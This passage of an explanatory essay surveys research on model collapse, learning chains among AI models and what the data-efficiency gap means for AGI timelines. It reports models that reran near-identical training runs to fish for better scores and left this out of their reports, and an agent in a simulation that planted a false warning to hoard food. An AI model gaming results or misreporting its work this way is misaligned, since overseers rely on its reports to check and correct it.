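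Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate a variance, which makes the expected loss zero. The typical chain still loses about 1 percent a round and collapses, but a few chains drift towards very wide curves and keep the average up. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what almost certainly happens in a single chain, since no developer can afford to train thousands of chains of large models and average them.

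Text loses variety in a similar way, starting with whatever is rare. If a model produces the word "ibex" once per million words on average, a million-word sample of its output has a 37 percent chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a sample without the word can't learn it, and neither can any later model in the chain.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists two sources of error in real models besides the sampling problem. The model may be unable to represent its training data exactly, and training may not find the best fit the model is capable of.

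### The alarm over model collapse and the reply

This list of errors comes from the study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues that made model collapse famous. It appeared in 2023 and then in *Nature* in 2024. The researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that perplexity on real text rose at first, then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. Later models mostly produced text that the first model would also have found likely, plus some sentences it would never have produced. The press compared the process to inbreeding and to poisoning.

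Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the worst results depend on throwing the old data away. If each generation's output is added to the human text instead of replacing it, the error stops growing.

The example with heights shows why. To keep it simple, follow only the mean and hold the variance fixed at v. The first fit, to real heights, has an average squared error of v/n. If each round replaces the data, each adds another v/n, and after 100 rounds the error is 100 times as large. If each round's new heights join the old ones, the kth batch is only 1/k of the pool, so its random error moves the mean only 1/k as far. After k rounds the average squared error is

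(v/n) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

and the sum in brackets never exceeds 1.65. By the hundredth round only 1 percent of the heights are real, yet the error is still less than 1.65 times that of a model fitted to real data alone.

Much of the later dispute was about what counts as collapse. Schaeffer's team, two of whom had also worked on the reply to Shumailov, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because they counted any increase in error as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same chart as evidence against collapse because the error hadn't grown without limit.

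Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues set a stricter standard, holding that any lasting share of synthetic data does serious damage and that mixing in real data helps only if the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. They are partly concerned that more data stops lowering the loss as quickly as the scaling law predicts. That could happen even if the error stayed bounded, so the two sides disagree less than their language suggests.

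Schaeffer and colleagues are right that nobody deletes the internet after training a model, which makes the replacement experiments a poor forecast for commercial models. They still expect some rare material to disappear, but say nobody knows how much. Models also learn from many sources rather than a single predecessor. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models and finds that a model collapses only if it is influenced, directly or through other models, by a model with no stable source of data. A model trained entirely on another model's output can remain stable if that other model has a stable source.

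Keeping the old data prevents a loss, but the next generation of models has better data to learn from only if some process favours good output over bad.

### Ten generations of self-training

Guo and colleagues tested whether selecting the training text makes a difference, using two open models with 7 billion weights each, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They started from 50,000 ordinary passages of text. In each generation, a model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts. In one version of the experiment, the next generation trained on all of this text, and in another on a random 70 percent. In the third, it trained on the best 70 percent, chosen by a larger model that scored each passage on whether a reader could answer questions from it, whether it contradicted itself and whether a summary kept its meaning.

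The main measure was compositional structure, which is how consistently sentences with similar meanings are built alike. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student" have the same roles in the same order, so they would raise the score. Human writing scores about 0.43. The table gives the results for LLaMA-2.

| Generation | No filter | Filter for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
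| Start | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

With the random filter, the score ended at 0.33, so discarding text without regard to quality hardly helped. Mistral gave almost the same results as LLaMA-2. A separate test measured whether models could interpret new combinations of familiar words, and the results followed the same pattern. Without a filter, accuracy rose from 34 to 39 percent and then fell to 21, but with the filter for usefulness it ended at 41.

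The early rise is hard to explain if collapse is only decay. It fits iterated learning, since the languages in the laboratory chains also became more regular as people passed them on, and stayed expressive only when people had to understand one another. Guo and colleagues also checked whether the models had simply tidied up messy text, by starting from artificial text that was already perfectly regular. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. The fall is clear, but such a small rise is rather weak support for their explanation of the rise.

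The models lost rare constructions first. After ten unfiltered generations, the rarest quarter of constructions had kept 32 percent of their original variety, while the most common quarter had kept 88 percent. Rhetorical questions and other forms that depend on the situation disappeared early, while simple statements survived. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, but "went" mostly lasted to the tenth. Irregular verb forms declined by 43 percent overall, but by only 15 percent with the filter for usefulness.

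Although this experiment is described as "self-training", human text influenced it in two ways. Each generation started from the original pretrained model, so it had already learned from human text before it trained on its predecessor's output. The model that scored the passages had also learned from human text. If each generation had started from its predecessor's weights instead, the chain might have decayed faster. Even with the filter, the score slipped after the fifth generation, so ten generations may be too few to show whether the structure lasts.

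A chain can also run without any training. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models rephrase a sentence 50 times, each time seeing only the previous version. When a model always chose its most probable next word, it soon fell into a loop. One model switched between "We start with a prologue" and "We begin with a prologue" indefinitely. With some randomness in the choice of words, the sentence kept changing for much longer. Some sentences also ended up repeating when two different models took turns. The procedure did not select for better sentences, so there is no reason to expect the fiftieth version to be better than the original.

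### Learning from the best of the last generation

Cook's team found that small networks that had never read any text improved clearly over generations. In one task, a network had to discover a fixed sequence of digits by guessing, gaining a point for each correct digit and losing one for each mistake. In another, it had to find the right order to visit targets on a 7-by-7 grid while seeing only the few squares in front of it.

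Each new generation could watch the highest-scoring member of the previous one perform the task, at first all the time, then less and less, and finally not at all. Only behaviour passed from one generation to the next. The learners received no reward for imitation, so they copied only as far as copying raised their own scores.

These networks passed the strict test. On the digits, when each generation trained from random weights, the second generation did better than a single network trained for as long as five generations. On the grid, successive generations also did better than a single training run of the same total length.

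Part of the advantage came from starting afresh. A network that trains for a long time tends to keep relying on what it learned first and stop improving. Resetting the last layers of a single network partly fixed this. But networks with both resets and a predecessor to watch did better than networks with either alone, so watching also helped.

In a version where networks adapted to new sequences without changing their weights, Cook and colleagues first trained them alongside a demonstrator that knew the answer but made deliberate mistakes. If the demonstrator was too reliable, the networks relied on it and explored too little, and later generations improved less. If it was too erratic, the networks never learned to copy it. Similarly, preschoolers who were shown how one part of a toy worked explored the rest of it less.

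### Solutions that every other model accepts

A game has a built-in score, but language models usually have to judge one another's work. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (Zhuang, 2025) describes POLIS, a system in which four small language models from different developers, each with 1 to 4 billion weights, attempted newly generated mathematics problems. The system kept a solution only if all three other models accepted it. The models then ranked the accepted solutions for qualities such as clarity, and all four trained on a shared store of the best ones.

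| Model | Average score before | Best other method | After POLIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BitCPM4 (1 billion weights) | 31.6 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion) | 37.0 | 49.4 | 55.9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 45.5 | 51.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 51.8 | 55.6 | 60.6 |

Average scores over four tests, three in mathematics and one in science, rose by 8.8 to 18.9 points. POLIS beat the best of six other training methods by 2.9 to 6.5 points. Gemma 3 gained nearly nine points without a stronger partner to copy, though the weaker models might have improved just by copying the strongest. The group therefore ended up ahead of where its best member had started. The hardest test contributed little to the gains; BitCPM4's score on it rose from 3.0 to 4.9 percent, less than one extra question out of 30.

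Without the mutual checking, the four models' average fell from 54.8 to 37.8, below the 41.5 they had started with. They still trained on one another's solutions, but now the errors spread too.

Requiring several checkers to agree can raise the share of accepted solutions that are right. Suppose half of all solutions are right, and a checker accepts 90 percent of right ones and 30 percent of wrong ones. With one checker, 75 percent of accepted solutions are right. If three checkers must all accept a solution and they make mistakes independently, about 73 percent of right solutions and 2.7 percent of wrong ones get through, so 96 percent of accepted solutions are right. If all three always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 75 percent.

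There is good reason to mix models from different developers. Mixed groups improved faster in POLIS than groups of similar models, and work on epistemic diversity has found that populations of varied models suffer less from collapse. But models trained on much the same web pages will share some errors, and voting among them can't remove those errors.

### What fits in a note

When one agent takes over another's unfinished work, it often gets only a short summary. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) measured how much knowledge survives the handover, using 56 small text worlds built with hidden rules. In one, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. Each attempt, or "life", earns up to five marks. A designer can state all the rules of a world in a 300-character note, and agents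 given that note nearly always succeed.

In the basic chain, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. For comparison, a single agent played eight lives and remembered all of them. The starting position changed every time, so a successor could use a rule but not a list of moves.

Chains accumulated knowledge. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks with no information and 3.77 in the last four lives of a chain. But the single agent reached 4.41, so the chain failed Cook's test. For most of the six models Liu tried, eight generations with notes did about as well as four lives of one agent with a memory.

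Liu then varied who could read what. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's scores in the ten worlds where its chains lost the most.

| What the new agent receives | Average marks in lives 5 to 8 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length, based on the record of all earlier lives | 3.47 |
| The full record itself | 4.29 |
| Nothing, because one agent plays every life | 4.24 |

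Changing the agent did no harm, and the length of the note explained only part of the loss. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. An agent can't yet write down a rule that can be found only by comparing several lives, and the observations that would reveal it are lost when the life that produced them ends. Agents kept a correctly stated fact in the next note 89 percent of the time but added a missing one only 14 percent of the time. Asking them to label their evidence or keep a list of open questions made little difference.

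GPT-6 Astra even did slightly better when fresh agents read the full record than when one agent had all the experience itself, by about half a mark in its ten worst worlds. The statistical margin was narrow, but this was the only arrangement in Liu's study in which a chain beat a single agent with the same total experience. An agent that reads the record isn't committed to its predecessors' wrong guesses, which may be the same benefit Cook's networks got from a fresh start.

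People seem to lose less than Liu's agents when they pass on what they have learned. In a 2021 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, chains of people who left messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as quickly as individuals with unlimited lives. However, Liu's agents faced a new starting position each time, and he has not yet tested people on his worlds.

### Invented languages and a society with notes

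Models can also pass on something that was never in the human record. *GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) asked two agents to treat an invented alien. One could see the symptoms and the other had the treatment manual. Every character they sent used a second of the patient's time. The agents wrote ordinary English when they had plenty of time, but developed codes when they had 150 seconds and could discuss conventions between rounds. One pair used "@L12gA" to replace a sentence of about thirty words on playing a gentle tone near all six faces of the alien for 12 seconds.

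After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions that defined the code. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. They asked about symbols they couldn't work out, and less about those they could break into familiar parts. Llama 3.3, which never invented a code of its own, learned part of one from Claude Sonnet 4.6's team.

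Selection here came from the time limit and the patient's recovery. The newcomers usually did worse than the original team, though one team's success rate rose from 85 to 97 percent after the swap, while another's fell from 94 to 55. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the ingredients for cumulative culture. That seems fair as a claim about ingredients, but there was only one handover, and nobody has shown a code improving from one generation to the next.

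Success in a task can also select for different habits in different models. In 2024, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents repeatedly decide how much to give one another. The half that earned the most survived each round of selection and advised the newcomers. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) reports that after ten generations of this experiment, giving had increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had not reliably increased with Gemini 1.5, and had decreased with GPT-4o. The original design couldn't separate the effects of selection from the models' own tendencies when writing new strategies, which may have caused some of these changes.

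In TerraLingua, agents had no task except to stay alive. Twenty of them started on a grid with scarce food, and each could live for at most 100 steps. They could move, share or steal energy, have offspring, and leave written notes that others could read, edit and extend. Some notes grew into plans for sharing energy. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep the food there for itself.

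The agents' notes showed signs of a flourishing culture. A second AI system traced which notes had influenced which, and in the main condition the longest line of descent averaged 175 steps. The notes were also more complex than in a version where agents could write notes but not read them. But the populations that couldn't read notes lasted longer, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671, probably because their agents had less to think about. The agents copied notes and elaborated on them, which meets two of the three criteria. The evidence for the third, that they kept the changes that helped, is weak, because hunger determined which agents had offspring but nothing tested the notes themselves.

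### How far checks can replace human input

A check on what models produce adds information by rejecting some of it. If it accepts a fraction f of the output, it adds at most log₂(1/f) bits per accepted item. Guo's filter kept 70 percent of passages, so it added at most about half a bit for each one it kept. A new 200-token passage by a human writer, at 3 bits a token, would add about 600 bits. The filter supplied less than a thousandth as much information, but that information was about whether a reader could use the passage, and it was enough to maintain the structure of the language for ten generations. A stricter check adds more per accepted item. If one attempted proof in a million is valid, a proof checker adds about 20 bits for each proof it accepts.

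Where a check's standard comes from matters as much as how strict the check is. Lean, which verified several of the AI proofs of 2026, checks a proof by logic alone, so models that train on the proofs it accepts can go beyond the human record. The checkers in POLIS and in Guo's experiment learned what a good answer looks like mostly from human text, so they supply human input indirectly and can pass on mistakes that are common in that text.

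Outside mathematics, the correction often has to come from an experiment. A thousand models could give the same melting point for a new alloy and all be wrong. More human writing can't replace the measurement, but a model in charge of a laboratory could make it. So to avoid decay, a population of models needs some source of correction that doesn't share its errors. A continuing supply of human text is one such source, but not the only one.

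People still set the standard wherever later generations of models clearly improved. Cook's team decided what earned a point, Liu wrote the hidden rules, and mathematicians wrote the definitions that Lean works from. Cook's networks come closest to meeting Barzun's test of rebuilding a culture from nothing, since some of them started each generation with random weights and no text. Over the generations, they learned a string of digits and the order of some targets on a small grid.

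## What the gap implies for the path to AGI

In nearly every experiment where models improved from one generation to the next, people decided what counted as success. How far AI can get with less of that help depends partly on how well a single model learns. Forecasters therefore often treat the data gap as evidence about when AGI will arrive, but they draw very different conclusions from it.

### A missing ingredient

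Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the underlying problem is generalisation, or applying what one has learned to new cases. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He and Patel both expected a second student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does very well, to have the better career.

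Sutskever doubts that evolution can fully explain the gap. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours may be relying on an inherited prior. But our ancestors didn't write computer programs, so if people also learn programming and mathematics quickly and reliably, he infers, they probably have a better general way of learning than models do. Part of it might be a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. A chess player who loses a queen knows at once that something went wrong, whereas a model in ordinary reinforcement learning gets no feedback until it has finished the task. Sutskever doesn't think a hundred times more scale would transform what models can do, and he wants the field to return to looking for new ideas.

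However, mathematics and programming are not neutral tests of learning ability. People invented both and have taught them to many students, so both may have adapted to human learners, as languages have. Students also come to them after years of schooling. Some of Sutskever's evidence is also out of date. In 2026, GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median human tester on most levels, which is hard to do without generalising.

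Steven Byrnes also thinks an important method is missing. As quoted in a LessWrong essay to which he replied, he guesses that human-level AI will need only "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch. He bases this mainly on his view of how much computing the brain does, and treats the data gap as secondary evidence.

Byrnes has a version of the driving example that accounts for the teenager's earlier life. Suppose developers let a general-purpose learning program spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then gave it 30 hours in a real car. Byrnes says no existing program would end up driving as well as a person. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it already, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

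But a program that could learn this way might still be too big to run in a car. The computer in Tesla's cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, and the brain has several thousand times as many synapses. In a reply to Byrnes, the essay's author gave a 60 percent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the game-playing program, could learn from about two years of varied driving to drive as well as a person. Byrnes disagrees, and nobody has tried it.

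Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from nearly the same premise and concludes that AGI isn't close. Bouchard lists data efficiency as one of six unsolved research problems, along with continual learning, generalisation, reliability, learning from video and planning tasks within tasks. Bouchard thinks that because nobody knows how to solve these problems, AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years and later dates are impossible to estimate.

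If breakthroughs are that unpredictable, though, one could come next year. A reader of the LessWrong essay pointed out that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers became central to training every leading model during 2025 alone. Bouchard's view that language models have made no progress on any of the six problems is also hard to defend after the results on Kalamang and ARC-AGI, although continual learning remains a serious weakness.

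### An unfair comparison

The essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) argues that no major ingredient is missing. It attributes most of the gap to comparing people who have years of experience with networks that have none, and small networks with a very large brain. It predicts that familiar methods will close most of the rest.

Its main example is a world model, a learned simulation in which a program can practise without acting in the real environment. The program DreamerV3 used one to learn, without human demonstrations, to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft, which takes thousands of decisions in a row. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to collect them without playing the game. It learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, then practised inside the simulation. Earlier programs that imitated human players used 100 times as much data and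 did worse.

Such practice saves data by using more computation. The essay therefore concludes that training an AGI would take at least a thousand times more computation than the best gaming processor can provide. If so, governments could still regulate AGI development by controlling access to large data centres. If Byrnes's guess is right, they would have little to control.

Byrnes replies that imagined practice should be counted too. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games, played 40 million games against itself. Even if a later version needed only 100 real games and imagined the rest, he would still want to know about the 40 million, because people who replay a game in their heads are mostly not taking in anything new at the time. He is right if the aim is to compare how people and programs learn. For a developer with plenty of computing power and little data, however, the number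 of real games matters more.

The essay never works out how much of the gap each explanation accounts for, which is a weakness. The savings estimated earlier from larger models and better training would reduce an adult's 40,000-fold advantage to between 45-fold and 100-fold, which supports much of the essay's case. But the methods it relies on for the rest have worked only in narrow settings, and inconsistently even there. EfficientZero V2 scored about seven times the human standard in the Atari game Asterix, but only about 100 points in Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the human standard is about 70,000.

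### Why an inefficient learner can still be cheap

Patel shares Sutskever's view that models learn poorly, but he thinks developers have made great progress by supplying more and better data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he points out that openly available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. Rivals can train on a leading model's answers, but they can't learn its settings or training tricks from them. He reasons that catching up should be harder if those tricks were driving progress.

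That doesn't quite follow, because better training methods also lead to better answers, and a rival who copies the answers gets some of the benefit. Methods have improved in at least one respect. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes collects three estimates, which imply that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. Adding more data can't explain this, since more data takes more computing, although better-chosen data could explain part of it.

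Patel thinks supplying data may be enough for common office work, because a company can train a model once and use it in billions of sessions. Let F be the cost of teaching a model a task, c the cost of having the model do it once, and w what a person would charge. The model is cheaper overall if it does the task more than n times, where

n = F / (w − c)

Suppose teaching a model a task costs $50 million, and each time the task is done, a person charges $40 and the model costs $2. The investment pays off after the model has done the task about 1.3 million times. If a more efficient learner cut the cost of teaching to a hundredth, it would pay off after about 13,000. Either learner would easily pay off on a task that office workers do a billion times a year, but only the more efficient one would pay off on a task done between 13,000 and 1.3 million times in total.

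Unlike training a model, training a person produces only one worker. Patel imagines somebody who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, but a company might pay to train a model that way. The *Dissolving* essay agrees that models could automate jobs rapidly even if they always needed a hundred times as much data as people.

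Patel expects the approach to fail for jobs that bring unfamiliar problems every day, including software engineering. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026, largely because AI will make them more useful. The best objection to his general claim is the mathematical results of 2026. An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, though nobody had written down a disproof for it to copy. Distance from the training data may therefore matter less than whether a computer can easily check the answer. Many office jobs have no such check, so Patel could still be right about them.

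### When the data runs short

Text is becoming scarce for the largest models. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate accounts for discarding poor text and training on the rest several times. The researchers expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had.

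In the *Dissolving* essay's list, Meta's Llama 4 Scout has the largest training set, at 40 trillion tokens. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, going from 40 to 300 trillion would remove about half of the loss that comes from limited text. Developers could make this substantial improvement only once, because people write new text slowly. If Patel is right that some leading models already train on hundreds of trillions of tokens, their developers may have little unused text left.

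Other skills have hardly any written record. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough for robots to do complex, open-ended work by themselves. New employees learn much of their job by watching colleagues and asking questions. What they learn may be useful in only one company, so if a model needed a great deal of data to learn the same things, that data would help with few tasks.

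Slow experiments limit a learner even if it has unlimited money. A plant breeder who gets one harvest a year can test a thousand varieties at once, but can't use this year's results to choose varieties until next year. If one learner needs five rounds of results and another needs fifty, the second takes 45 years longer, and running a million copies of it doesn't make the harvest come sooner.

### Learning from experience

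In 2025, Sutton and fellow reinforcement learning researcher David Silver proposed that AI systems should get most of their data from their own experience. A system would act over months or years instead of in short conversations, and judge its success by what happened in the world instead of by a person's opinion of its plan. For example, a health assistant could track a user's sleep and heart rate to learn which advice works.

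In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", the best example of what experience can add is AlphaProof, a program for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated another 100 million by attempting problems itself. Experience of this kind is easy to collect and, unlike human text, can't run out.

Experience of the physical world is slow to collect, so an inefficient learner would still be at a disadvantage. An assistant learning from a user's sleep gets only one night of data a day, so it would be useless if it needed thousands of nights to learn one fact. Silver and Sutton's proposal therefore gets around the shortage of text but still needs an efficient learner wherever results arrive slowly. World models could help if their simulations are accurate.

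Today's language models may not yet be very good at this kind of learning. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to measure whether models can learn from experience, and the results suggest that they struggle. GPT-6 Astra succeeded with unfamiliar games two months later, so models may already struggle less.

Sutskever wants to build a system that learns on the job. He compares it to a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but could train as a programmer or a doctor. Patel adds that developers might merge what many copies of the system had learned in different jobs. That way, a system that learned only as well as one person could soon know far more than any person, since people can't merge their brains.

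### Whether AI can fix its own inefficiency

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve data efficiency. This could work even if the first automated researchers learn inefficiently, as long as they are good enough at research.

Epoch AI tested part of that plan in October 2026. It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training method, giving each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO is relevant here because learning only from pass-or-fail scores is one reason training takes so many attempts.

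Neither model came close to matching SDPO. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and a fairer comparison reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports barely mentioned this or left it out. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Two newer models, whose training data probably included descriptions of SDPO, did not fully match it either, so implementing a known idea was also difficult.

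This is one test, and it compares the models with an invention that had already succeeded. Most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail too, and Owen and Bye don't report how often other researchers would have matched SDPO with the same resources. But the misleading reports are a problem whatever the human success rate, because somebody has to check the work.

Models did much better at choosing experiments for a research problem that somebody else had set. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight new problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist harmful prompts. Participants described experiments, and a separate AI system coded and ran them, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one processor. The researchers compared the time a model needed to reach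 a given score with the time the best expert on that problem needed.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, though the uncertainty is large (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). At 2.3 times the experts' efficiency, it would need about 17 hours to reach a result that took an expert 40. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models on this test has doubled about every three months.

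This is a kind of data efficiency, because the models learned more than the experts did from each hour of experiments. A child who asks about the middle shade instead of waiting to hear random ones has a similar advantage. The models' efficiency is hard to reconcile with the view that they are poor learners in every respect, though Opus 5.5 needed a huge amount of training to reach it. The problems also had quick feedback and results that were easy to check. The quality of the models' final results has improved much more slowly than their efficiency. It has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

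The broadest evidence comes from the nonprofit evaluator METR, which spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI and was confident that faster growth in computing did not explain it.

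Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evaluators saw nothing that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

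Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show that AI is making models more data-efficient. If AI helped Anthropic's staff write practice tasks and grading programs twice as quickly, the company's models would improve faster even without learning more from each task. To test the companies' plan directly, researchers would have to measure whether new models reach the same skill with fewer examples, and how much of the reduction came from ideas AI contributed.

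### What follows from each explanation

If the gap comes mostly from priors, pretraining is an inefficient way to give a model what people get from their genes and early experience, but a developer only has to do it once. A pretrained model should then learn new things about as quickly as an educated adult. Models already come close to this when the material fits in the prompt. The main obstacles to AGI would be making that learning last and supplying experience that text leaves out, such as handling objects. Neither would obviously require the new learning principle that Sutskever is looking for.

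If the brain has a much better algorithm, the arrival of AGI is harder to predict. Researchers might find the algorithm next year or, as Bouchard's argument allows, take decades. They might not need the largest computers. Sutskever points out that the inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 processors in any experiment, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. Companies that already own huge data centres could then use the discovery on a large scale almost at once, so progress might be sudden. If the algorithm also needed very little computing, as Byrnes expects, many other people could use it too.

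If most of the extra text goes into breadth of knowledge, the gap between the trillions of words a model is trained on and the millions a child hears mainly reflects how many subjects the model covers. The gap would then give little reason to expect AGI either soon or late. A model that knows thousands of subjects could still be slow to learn a new job, or it could learn the job quickly from a few examples in its prompt. Developers could use less text by building narrower models, but AGI is supposed to be broad, so building it would still require data on most of the things people do.
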